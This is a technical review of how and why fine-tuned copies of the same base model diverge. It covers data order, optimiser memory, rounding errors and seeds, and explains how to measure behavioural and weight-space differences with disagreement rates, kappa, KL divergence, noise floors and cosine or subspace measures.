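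A developer would also like to estimate the order effect from sample data and use it to forecast what happens on new data from the same tasks. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this on four other models. They computed the bracket from one sample, made the updates with a second, and measured the change in loss on a third. In 73 of 120 cases, the step size their method required was outside the permitted range, which made the overall result invalid under their own rules.

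The predictions were also poor in the remaining 47 cases. The median cosine between the predicted and actual directions was 0.043, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When both sides used the same data, the median was 0.9987. The forecasts of the change in loss were far less accurate than predicting no change.

In these tests, the order effect seems to depend mostly on the particular minibatches and much less on the two tasks in general. This would explain why reshuffling the same data produces different weights, and why nobody can predict those weights just from knowing what the data are about. However, each sample contained only 60 to 128 examples per task, and larger samples might give steadier estimates.

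### When the optimiser has a memory

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current gradient. Developers usually fine-tune language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients, a running average of their squares and a count of the steps. It moves the weights along the first average, divided by the square root of the second. A gradient's effect on the weights therefore depends on the gradients before it.

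An optimiser that uses a running average of gradients can make the order of training matter even without curvature. Suppose the gradient is −1 for task A and 3 for task B at every value of the weight, and the model takes one step on each task. Plain gradient descent ends at the same point in either order. Now suppose the optimiser instead follows an average that starts at 0, and at each step keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the new gradient. With a step size of 0.1, training on A then B gives averages of −0.1 and 0.21, which move the weight from 0 to −0.011. Training on B then A gives averages of 0.3 and 0.17, which move it from 0 to −0.047.

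Halving the step size halves this difference but would quarter the effect of curvature, so the optimiser's memory is the more important cause when steps are small. Sweeney proved in separate work that reordering data has this kind of first-order effect in optimisers such as AdamW, whose memory advances once per step regardless of step size. Both *Commutator Memory* and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko cite that work.

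In the simple example, the difference would disappear if training continued, because later steps would apply what remained of both gradients. With AdamW, the difference may remain, because AdamW has also divided each move by a number that depends on earlier gradients.

The formula for plain gradient descent therefore predicts ordinary fine-tuning runs poorly. Sweeney reports that after 20 steps with AdamW, the formula correctly predicted the better of two orders only 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula explains why order matters, but for AdamW it doesn't reliably predict the effect's size or direction.

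### What the order leaves behind

If training in a different order changes the weights in a particular direction, the finished weights might reveal which order a developer used. Sweeney tested this on four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, taking one step of plain gradient descent on each of two kinds of text, in both orders. The texts came from six domains, including computer code, news and law. Sweeney then compared the difference between the two resulting models with the bracket to infer which had seen which domain first, and was right in 66 of 72 cases.

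The method needs both models. Given only one, it did no better than chance on three of the four base models, so it cannot yet recover the training history of a single published copy.

The difference also shows up in specific tokens. Sweeney calculated how much each token contributes to the gap in loss between the two orders. For code and law, nine of the 20 most affected tokens were digits. Sweeney suggests this may be because code uses numbers to index lists and legal texts use them to number sections. In Qwen-3-4B, reducing the weight of the ten most harmful tokens in training shrank the gap by a median of 32%. Doing the same to other tokens of similar frequency shrank it by 0.2%.

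When Sweeney recomputed the bracket from separate minibatches, 93% to 97% of the top 20 tokens stayed the same, against 35% to 49% for random directions. This does not necessarily contradict the failed forecast, because recovering a list of tokens is an easier test than predicting a direction across all the trained weights. Code and law may also differ from each other more consistently than the short classification tasks that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used. Nobody has run both tests on the same models and data.

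The trace fades if training continues. In 20 further runs on Qwen-3-4B, Sweeney gave both models the same additional batches from a third domain. In the 18 runs that began with a difference in the expected direction, a median of 27% of it remained after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. These percentages include only the part of the difference that still points in the original direction, so the two models could remain just as far apart if the difference between them changed direction.

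Methods that edit weights directly can produce much larger order effects. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, erased facts from three small models by calculating a change to the weights, without gradient steps. Erasing facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in opposite orders gave weights that differed by 81% to 100% of the size of the whole edit. For the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python, which have little in common, the difference was 47% to 68%.

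In one of the models, the order of the edits also determined whether the model kept a fact about the Colosseum that neither edit had targeted. The loss on that fact was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other, where the model had largely lost it. The experiment covered six facts and did not repeat runs with other seeds, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

### Going back to an earlier setting

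Training history includes the settings as well as the data. In physics, a system shows hysteresis if its state depends on past conditions as well as present ones. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for a similar effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

DPO has a setting called β. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure on the model, although in the usual derivation β is the weight on staying close to the starting model. This disagreement affects how to interpret β, but not whether the path to a given β makes a difference.

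Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open model, along two paths. One ran for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the other for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Pollanen used a handful of test questions to measure how strongly the model favoured the right answer over a wrong one. A positive score means it favoured the right answer. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Test | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value (paired t-test) |
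|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

All three averages were worse on the longer path, but the statistical evidence is mixed. The result for false claims is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The other two are, but they would not be after a standard correction for running three tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017. A Wilcoxon test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, gave a p-value of 0.0625 for logic. That is the lowest value possible with five pairs, so the study was too small for this test to show significance at 0.05.

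A more serious weakness in the design is that the second path was twice as long. Two hundred extra steps at 0.01 might have lowered the scores just as much, without any exposure to 0.02. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would have separated the two explanations, but Pollanen does not report one. The experiment shows that two training histories with the same final setting can produce different models, which is unsurprising when one history is twice as long. It does not show that the earlier setting caused the difference.

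### How small a difference is enough?

Data order and settings are fairly large differences between runs, but a run might also be sensitive to much smaller ones. To measure this, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and added a small disturbance to the copy's weights. They then trained both versions to the end with the same data in the same order and all other randomness removed, so any divergence had to come from the disturbance.

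The main measure was the loss barrier, the rise in loss on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. For a small image classifier trained from random weights, changing a single weight at the beginning was enough to produce a barrier. The same kind of disturbance had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about 10% of the scale of the initial weights to produce a barrier.

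This early sensitivity seems to depend more on the network's state than on the kind of disturbance. At the start of training, random disturbances and disturbances along a training gradient both led to large barriers. Raising the learning rate more slowly and using a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers.

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where small differences grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the barriers nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially. The analogy still holds in that a small difference is enough to separate two runs.

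Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already been through the sensitive early period. As one would expect, Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. The image classifiers were more stable the longer they had been pretrained.

Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. The team fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers. OLMo, a more recent open model, could also become less stable with longer pretraining when the team fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. The team speculates that very long pretraining makes a model brittle, but did not test this.

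Changing one weight at the beginning of training can be enough to make two runs diverge, so rounding errors might be enough too. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model three times for 100 steps, with the same seed, code, settings and initial weights. Two runs used the same machine, and the third used another with the same type of chip.

After the first step, at least 93 of the 99 weight matrices and vectors differed between runs, although the overall difference was only 0.00025% of the size of the weights. By step 100, the difference had grown to about 2%, whether the runs used the same machine or different ones. The training log, which printed values to four digits, first showed a difference in gradient size at steps 4 to 6 and in loss at steps 7 to 26, depending on the pair of runs.

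A likely source of the difference is the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The software Chang and colleagues used for attention adds up gradients in an order that can vary between runs. They did not isolate this step, so we can't be sure it is the cause.

Over a full pretraining run, rounding errors changed the weights almost as much as a new seed did. Two complete runs from one seed, on the same type of hardware, ended at a distance of 1.32 times the size of the weights. Runs with different seeds ended 1.42 times that size apart, about the distance between two unrelated sets of weights of equal size (√2, or 1.41).

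Runs with the same seed stayed much closer together in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In short fine-tuning tests, the losses of two such runs matched for two steps and differed from the third step onward. After full supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the repeat ended at a distance of 6.40 from the original, while a run with a new data order ended at 34.3. Rounding errors therefore produced about 19% of the distance that reordering did, compared with 93% of the new-seed distance in pretraining.

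The 6.40 comes from a single pair of runs. Chang and colleagues also trained twelve copies a second time after changing how the work was divided among the chips, which changes only the order of additions. These pairs ended between 7.43 and 10.31 apart, so the first pair's distance was not unusually large. The proportion depends on the kind of training. In a test of DPO alone, a repeat with the same seed ended 1.67 from the original, more than half the distance of about 3.05 that a new data order produced.

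The contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are more stable. Stability may not be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuning runs were also much shorter and had less time to drift. The repeat run is a useful reference for comparing two fine-tuned copies. Rounding alone could produce a distance of 6 or 7 between two copies made with this recipe, but not a distance of 34.

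## How is a difference in behaviour measured?

A distance of 34 between two copies' weights is more than rounding errors produce, but a developer can't tell from it whether the copies answer anyone differently. That requires giving both copies the same prompts and comparing their outputs. This comparison is the standard for judging every other distance, because a difference inside the copies matters to their users only if it changes what the copies do. Different ways of comparing the outputs can give different results.

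| Measure | What it compares | A difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | Overall accuracy, or another average | Errors on different items that cancel out |
| Disagreement rate | The answer to each item | A change in confidence that leaves the answer the same |
| Chance-corrected error agreement | Which items each copy gets wrong | Two different wrong answers to one question |
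| KL divergence | The probabilities of all possible outputs | Whether a change in wording changes the meaning |
| Correlation of behaviour profiles | The rate of one behaviour on each prompt | An equal rise or fall in the rate on every prompt |

### Equal scores, different answers

The simplest measure is the difference between two copies' average scores, such as their accuracy on a test. Suppose two copies answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gets only questions 1 to 6 right, and the other gets only questions 5 to 10 right. Both score 60%, so the difference is zero, but they give the same answer only on questions 5 and 6.

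The disagreement rate, also called churn, is the share of items on which two copies give different answers. In this example it is 80%.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five random seeds on each of several tasks, then compared all ten pairs of copies. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the copies averaged 85.1% accuracy, and two copies gave the same answer 94.8% of the time. On COPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects, average accuracy was 73.2%, and two copies agreed only 67.6% of the time.

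Accuracy limits how much two copies can disagree. Klabunde and colleagues give bounds for copies with error rates e₁ and e₂. The disagreement rate is at least |e₁ − e₂| and at most e₁ + e₂ (or 1, if the sum is larger). Two copies that are each wrong on 5% of items can disagree on at most 10% of items, even if they never get the same item wrong.

Pairwise comparisons can also understate disagreement within a larger group. If five copies each get a different 2% of the items wrong, any two of them disagree on 4% of the items, but at least one copy differs from the others on 10%.

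Small differences in average score are often due to luck with the test items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. Fine-tuned copies of the larger version of BERT, however, did differ in underlying accuracy, while copies of the smaller version hardly did.

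### Correcting for agreement by chance

Two copies that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most items even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Both are right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so on a yes-or-no test they agree on 82% by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

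c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and, if c_obs is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two copies agree on 94% of items, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of 1 means that they make errors on exactly the same items, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers and people find the same pictures hard. The classifiers' errors overlapped strongly with one another's but hardly more than chance with people's. Comparing accuracy could not have revealed this difference.

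Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) later found a simple interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two models are equally accurate, and one copies the other's response with some probability and otherwise responds independently, κ equals the probability of copying. In the example above, the second copy behaves as if it took two-thirds of its responses from the first.

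The formula gives a κ of about 0.79 for BoolQ and 0.17 for COPA when applied to Zhou and colleagues' averages. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show most of the agreement seen on COPA. But accuracy also varied much more between seeds on COPA, and this lowers κ by itself. For example, two models with accuracies of 90% and 70% can agree on at most 80% of items, so their κ cannot exceed 0.41. If one model makes no errors, κ is zero however accurate the other is.

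Klein and colleagues also found that κ is noisy. Even with 400 items, a 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, and many published differences between vision models were not statistically significant. They recommend bootstrapping: repeatedly drawing a random sample of test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ each time to see how much it varies.

### Comparing whole distributions

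Each measure so far reduces an output to a single answer, which discards most of what a language model computes. KL divergence compares the probabilities directly. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose one copy gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another copy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then

KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats

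A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and 0.027 nats is about 0.039 bits. Swapping the two copies gives 0.029 nats, so the order matters. Researchers who want a symmetric measure often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results. For these two copies, it is about 0.007 nats.

Both copies rank A highest, so under greedy decoding they produce the same token and the disagreement rate is zero. Under sampling, they can produce different tokens. If a simple decoder uses the same random number for both, a number between 0.6 and 0.7 makes the first copy pick A and the second pick B, which happens 10% of the time. With independent random numbers, the copies would differ 51% of the time, but two samples from the first copy alone would differ 46% of the time. Sharing the random number removes nearly all of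 the disagreement caused by random sampling rather than by differences between the copies.

The KL divergence between two copies' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the next-token KL at every position, averaged over texts written by the first copy. At 0.027 nats per token, the divergence reaches 2.7 nats over 100 tokens. A typical text of that length by the first copy is then about 15 times as probable under that copy as under the other, even though each token is only weak evidence of which copy wrote it.

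Two copies soon produce different texts, even when they sample with the same random numbers. If they choose different tokens 10% of the time at each position, 35% of text pairs still match after ten tokens and about 0.003% after a hundred. Once two texts differ, comparing them position by position is pointless, because each copy is continuing a different text. To calculate KL, an investigator gives both copies the same text and compares their probabilities at each position, so both copies always have the same context.

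### How large is a typical KL value?

A KL value means little on its own. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide values for comparison in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They had each model assign a probability to the same 10,000 passages, then estimated the KL between two models from how much the difference in their log probabilities varied across passages. They report KL in bits per byte of text so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

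| Models compared | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in pretraining | 0.067 |
| Pretraining runs with different seeds | 0.12 |
| A base model and a fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| A model before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

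If a token is about four bytes long, the toy example's 0.039 bits per token is about 0.01 bits per byte, similar to the gap between neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining. The median for fine-tuning is more than half of the roughly 0.71 bits of information per byte that the passages carry. The mean was much higher than the median, at 1.5, which suggests that a few fine-tuned models had moved very far from their bases.

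The table does not show that fine-tuning changes a model more than a new pretraining run does. The runs with different seeds all come from one small model, Pythia-410M, and the passages resemble its training data, while the fine-tuned models are a mixed collection of 66 public pairs. The table also compares fine-tuned models with their bases, not with each other. Two copies of one base may be closer to each other than either is to the base, or further apart.

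Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision (quantization) shifted its outputs about as much as the median fine-tuning did, and the shift was in nearly the same direction for all the Llama-2 models tested. If one of two copies runs at lower precision, an investigator could easily mistake the effect of quantization for an effect of training.

Kishino and colleagues also found that between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of pretraining, a Pythia model's weights kept drifting while its outputs stayed almost the same. The squared distance between the weights and their starting point grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but KL grew only with about the 0.2 power of that number. At these rates, ten times as many steps would multiply the squared weight distance by about ten but KL by only about 1.6.

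### Which tokens do the seeds disagree about?

An average KL can hide large differences between tokens and between stages of training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with each size pretrained using five seeds. At checkpoints throughout training, they calculated the average next-token KL between models that differed only in seed, at 4,662 positions in a text.

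For about the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so the distance between seeds barely changed. From then until about step 256, the seeds rapidly became more alike because they were all learning the same token frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply as they began to use context, evidently in different ways. After that they slowly converged again, with the larger models converging faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

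The loss fell throughout, so two models can both get better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that training runs are converging on the same behaviour.

The seeds converged most on frequent tokens and on function words, such as determiners and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than before training. KL was also very low for word endings that the context makes almost certain, such as "ptions" (0.013, compared with 2.87 for "LEY").

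Fehlauer and colleagues did not study copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint, which share this entire history. If the pattern carries over to such copies, an average over all tokens would make two of them look more alike than they are on the words that carry most of the meaning. Reporting KL separately for content words would guard against this with little extra work.

### Behaviour profiles and sampling noise

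KL covers every possible output, but a safety evaluator may care about only one kind of behaviour, such as refusing a request. A behaviour profile records how often a model shows that behaviour on each prompt in a fixed set. Chang and colleagues compared 150 models this way. They sampled 20 replies to every prompt and calculated the correlation between the profiles of each pair of models.

A correlation shows whether the same prompts produce the behaviour in both models, but not whether both models show it equally often. If one copy refuses three requests 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and another refuses them 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, the correlation is exactly 1 although the second copy refuses far more. Similarly, Fehlauer and colleagues note that two models that predict only from word frequency and differ only in temperature would correlate almost perfectly in the surprisal they assign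 to each token, while KL divergence would show the difference. An evaluator should therefore report each model's average rate alongside the correlation.

Sampling noise lowers the correlation, even between two measurements of the same model. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the rate measured from 20 replies has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Suppose the model's true refusal rates average 0.5 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and therefore a variance of 0.09. Sampling 20 replies per prompt adds an average variance of 0.008, so two independent measurements correlate at 0.09/0.098, or about 0.92. With five replies per prompt, the correlation falls to 0.74.

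This correlation between repeated measurements is called the reliability, ρ. Chang and colleagues estimated it for each model by splitting the 20 replies into two sets of ten and correlating the two resulting profiles. Ten replies are noisier than 20, so they adjusted the result, r_half, with the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ = 2r_half / (1 + r_half)

If the halves correlate at 0.82, the reliability of the full set is about 0.90. Spearman's correction then estimates what the correlation between two models, a and b, would be without sampling noise:

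r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

If the raw correlation is 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives 0.80/√0.765, or about 0.915, so noise accounted for more than half of the raw correlation's shortfall from 1.

The correction assumes that the noise in one profile is independent of the noise in the other. If an investigator samples both copies with the same seeds, the same random variation can affect both and make the corrected value too high. An automatic judge can also inflate the value if it mislabels nearly identical replies from both copies, because the shared error looks like agreement. With few replies per prompt, the reliabilities are uncertain and the corrected value can exceed 1, so it is better to collect more replies than to rely on a larger correction.

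### Which repeat run sets the noise floor?

Removing sampling noise still leaves the differences that arise when a developer repeats the training. Each kind of repeat supplies a different noise floor.

| Repeat | What can differ | What the result is a floor for |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the same copy again | Random draws, and rounding while generating text | A claim that two copies differ at all |
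| Fine-tune again with the same seed | Also rounding during fine-tuning | A claim that a new seed or other change to fine-tuning had an effect |
| Fine-tune again with a new seed | Also the order of examples and any random initial values | A claim that different data or settings had an effect |
| Pretrain again, then fine-tune | Also everything that varies between pretraining runs | A claim about a training recipe, whatever the base |

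Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model on two datasets, and the copies disagree on 9% of test items. Sampling one copy twice gives 4% disagreement, so the copies seem to differ. Repeating the fine-tuning gives 5% disagreement with the same seed and 8% with a new seed. The new seed is the right comparison, and 9% is hardly more than 8%. The developer therefore has no good evidence that the choice of dataset mattered, although comparing 9% with 4% would have suggested that it did.

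A new pretraining run would be the wrong floor for this question because it would introduce differences that two copies of one base cannot have, and these might hide a real effect of the data. A new pretraining run becomes necessary if the developer claims that the dataset would have the same effect on another base model. Chang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning seed and the pretraining seed separately. They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and trained two partial reruns, one keeping only the initial weights and the other only the data order.

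One repeat with a new seed gives a single disagreement rate but doesn't show how much that rate would vary. To tell whether 9% is really above the floor, a developer needs to train several copies with new seeds and compare the spread of their disagreement rates with the spread across datasets.

### Only the prompts tested

All these measures describe behaviour on a particular set of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may be very similar on one set and not on another. Taking more samples per prompt or lowering the noise floor does not help with this problem.

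Adding prompts improves the measurement only for the kind of prompts being sampled. If two copies give the same answer to 300 randomly chosen prompts, an investigator can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of prompts from that source. The copies could still disagree more often on prompts in another language, much longer conversations or requests written to get around a refusal. When Kishino and colleagues replaced their 10,000 passages with another random 10,000 from the same collection, the new KL values between Pythia checkpoints correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. They did not test passages from a different kind of source, so this result does not show whether the values would be similar there.

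## What does the distance between two sets of weights tell us?

Comparing two copies' weights takes only the two files and some arithmetic. It uses no prompts, so the result doesn't depend on which prompts someone chose. But a model's behaviour depends on what its weights do to inputs, which the distance between weights doesn't measure. Two copies can therefore behave alike even if their weights are far apart, or behave differently when their weights are close.

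### Distance, cosine and overlap

If θ is a list of all of a model's weights, two copies of one base are θ₁ = θ₀ + Δ₁ and θ₂ = θ₀ + Δ₂. The Euclidean distance between them is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

d = ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ = ‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖

The base weights cancel, so the distance is the same whether an investigator subtracts the full weights or only the updates.

A distance of 34 means little unless we know how large the weights or the updates are. The relative distance between two updates divides by their typical size:

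D = ‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖ / √(‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

Other relative distances use a different denominator from D. Chang and colleagues measured distances of 1.32 and 1.42 between pretraining runs, but they divided by the size of the full weights, so these values are not comparable with D.

The cosine measures direction and ignores size:

cos = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

It is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite ways. For two updates of equal size, the cosine determines the relative distance:

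D = √(2 − 2cos)

Orthogonal updates of equal size therefore lie at a relative distance of √2, or about 1.41, just as two people who walk 3 km from the same spot, one north and one east, end up about 4.24 km apart. With millions of weights, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to orthogonal. Unrelated updates of equal size will therefore usually give a value near 1.41, so that value is not by itself a sign that training drove two copies apart.

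Subspace overlap asks whether two updates use the same set of directions, whatever they do with them. A LoRA update BA responds only to the parts of its input that A picks out, which form a subspace of at most r dimensions. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, the overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / r

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages r/d. An update and its exact opposite have a cosine of −1 but an overlap of 1, because they change the response to the same inputs in opposite ways.

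### Comparing full weights or only updates

The cosine between two copies' full weights is usually close to 1 because each copy is the same base plus a comparatively small update. If the base weights have norm 100 and each update has norm 3 and is orthogonal to the base, the cosine is about 0.998 even when the two updates point in opposite directions.

| The two updates | Cosine between updates | Cosine between full weights |
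|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal | 0 | 0.9991 |
| Opposite | −1 | 0.9982 |

A cosine of 0.998 between two models' full weights is good evidence that they share a base, since unrelated networks would score near 0. It gives almost no information about whether their training had similar effects, because even opposite updates hardly lower it. An investigator can compare those effects using the cosine between the updates, but computing it requires subtracting the base model's weights from each model's weights.

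### Orthogonal updates with the same effect

Even the cosine between two updates can mislead. For example, a model might add two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with weight 1, and only receive inputs whose two coordinates are equal, such as (3, 3). If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the first weight in one copy and 0.1 to the second weight in another, the cosine between the updates is 0, even though both copies give the same output for every input they receive.

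The two updates, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), are orthogonal, and their relative distance is 1.41. But on the input (3, 3), the first copy computes 1.1 × 3 + 3 = 6.3 and the second computes 3 + 1.1 × 3 = 6.3. They give the same output on every input with equal coordinates. They differ only on unfamiliar inputs such as (1, 0), where the first copy gives 1.1 and the second gives 1.

A much larger update can leave the output unchanged on some inputs. If a third copy adds 5 to the first weight and subtracts 5 from the second, its update is about 70 times as large as the others. On (3, 3), it gives 6 × 3 − 4 × 3 = 6, the same as the base. On (1, 0), it gives 6, while the base gives 1.

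To compare effects, an investigator can weight each direction by how much the inputs actually use it. For a weight matrix with input x, the average product of two updates' effects is

average of (Δ₁x) · (Δ₂x) = trace(Δ₁ C Δ₂ᵀ)

where C is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The ordinary cosine treats C as the identity matrix, as if all input directions were equally common and unrelated to one another. In the toy model the two channels always move together, and using the true C raises the cosine from 0 to 1. The price is that the measure once again depends on a choice of inputs.

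### Different numbers, same function

Two different sets of weights can also produce exactly the same output on every input. One way to get such a pair is to reorder a network's hidden units. Suppose a network has two hidden units with incoming weights 2 and 5 and outgoing weights 1 and 3, and each unit sets negative results to zero. If a developer swaps the units along with their weights, the output doesn't change, but the list of weights goes from (2, 5, 1, 3) to (5, 2, 3, 1). The distance between the two lists is 5.1, compared with a distance of 6.2 from either list to zero.

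Real networks have thousands of hidden units per layer, which can be arranged in an enormous number of equivalent orders. Nothing makes two separately pretrained models share an order, so part of the distance between them may come only from how their units are arranged. Two copies of one base model start with the same order, and fine-tuning seldom moves the weights far enough to change it, so reordering matters for them mainly if someone does it deliberately.

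LoRA factors have a symmetry of their own. For any invertible r × r matrix Q,

(BQ)(Q⁻¹A) = BA

If B and A are single numbers, B = 2 and A = 3 give the same update as B = 6 and A = 1. Comparing the stored factors would suggest a difference where there is none. For this reason, *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) and *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) compare the products BA. The same symmetry means that merging adapters by averaging their factors can give the wrong update. In the example, the average factors are 4 and 2, whose product is 8, although both adapters had an update of 6.

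| Measure | After reordering one model's hidden units | After rewriting one adapter's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean or relative distance between weights | Changes | Stays the same |
| Cosine between updates BA | Changes | Stays the same |
| Overlap of the updates' subspaces | Can change | Stays the same |
| Distance between stored B and A matrices | Changes | Changes |
| Singular values of each weight matrix | Stay the same | Stay the same |

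Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along each of its main directions. Both operations leave them unchanged because they don't depend on what those directions are. This also makes them a weak test of similarity, since two matrices with the same singular values can turn the same input into quite different outputs.

### Fifteen seeds, one function

Trained adapters can resemble the toy model closely. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* adapts Qwen3-Omni, a multimodal model with about 30 billion parameters, to predict the brain activity of four people watching television and films. A separate readout turns the model's layer 32 activations into predictions. The paper trains this setup with 15 seeds and compares all 105 pairs of runs.

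The average cosine between two seeds' updates was 0.026, and the relative distance was 1.396. The updates were not small, since the largest singular value of an update was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix it modified. Judging by weight distance alone, the adapters seem to have learned unrelated things.

The adapters' effects on activations were much more alike. The team measured how each adapter shifted the activations from those of the frozen model, then calculated the cosine between the shifts from two seeds.

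| Where the team compared two seeds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | 0.026 |
| Change in one module's output, on real inputs | 0.151 |
| Change in activations after one layer | 0.355 |
| After sixteen layers | 0.595 |
| At layer 32, which feeds the readout | 0.860 |

The final predictions were closer still. With one shared readout, the changes in prediction correlated at 0.934. The part of a prediction specific to one seed correlated at −0.003 with the measured brain activity, so it seems to have been noise.

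The step from 0.026 to 0.151 is the toy model's effect on a larger scale, because real inputs use some directions far more than others. The further rise through the layers is harder to explain. Independent seed noise from each layer would gradually average out, but the team calculated that this would bring agreement to between 0.82 and 0.87 by layer 8, and the measured agreement was only 0.43 to 0.54. A plausible alternative is that the training loss depends on the adapters only through the activations at layer 32, so training forces agreement there and leaves earlier layers freer to differ. The drop to between 0.74 and 0.82 by the model's last layer, which the readout never uses, fits this explanation, but the team did not test it.

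### When weight distance ranks changes wrongly

The brain-encoding adapters show that a large distance can accompany a small difference in function. A study of microscope images shows that distances can also rank differences in function incorrectly. In *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) trained LoRA adapters to recognise normal tissue, so that a detector could flag folds, ink and other flaws on a slide. They varied which image patches counted as normal during training, then measured how much clean tissue the detector wrongly flagged.

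| What changed between two adapters | Relative distance | Share of clean tissue flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with marker ink removed, same seed | 0.26 | 0.102 → 0.103 |
| Another method of finding tissue, same seed | 0.32 | 0.103 → 0.016 |
| A third method of finding tissue, same seed | 0.22 | 0.016 → 0.009 |
| New seed, same patches as in the second row's result | about 1.09 | 0.016 → 0.012 |

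Removing the ink moved the adapters' weights almost as far as the first change of tissue method, but only the change of method reduced the errors. A new seed moved the weights more than three times as far as either and made little difference to the errors. Ranking these changes by weight distance would therefore put the seed first, although it affected the errors much less than the tissue method did.

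The seed has this effect because it sets the starting values of A, so two runs with the same seed start from the same A and stay close. Moutselos and Maglogiannis conclude that a seed-to-seed distance in weights is not a valid noise floor for comparing adapters. Against a floor of 1.09, a distance of 0.32 would look like no change, even though the errors fell by more than five-sixths. Repeating a run with the same A and a new data order would give a fairer floor, but the table's first three rows suggest that even distances above that floor might not reflect errors.

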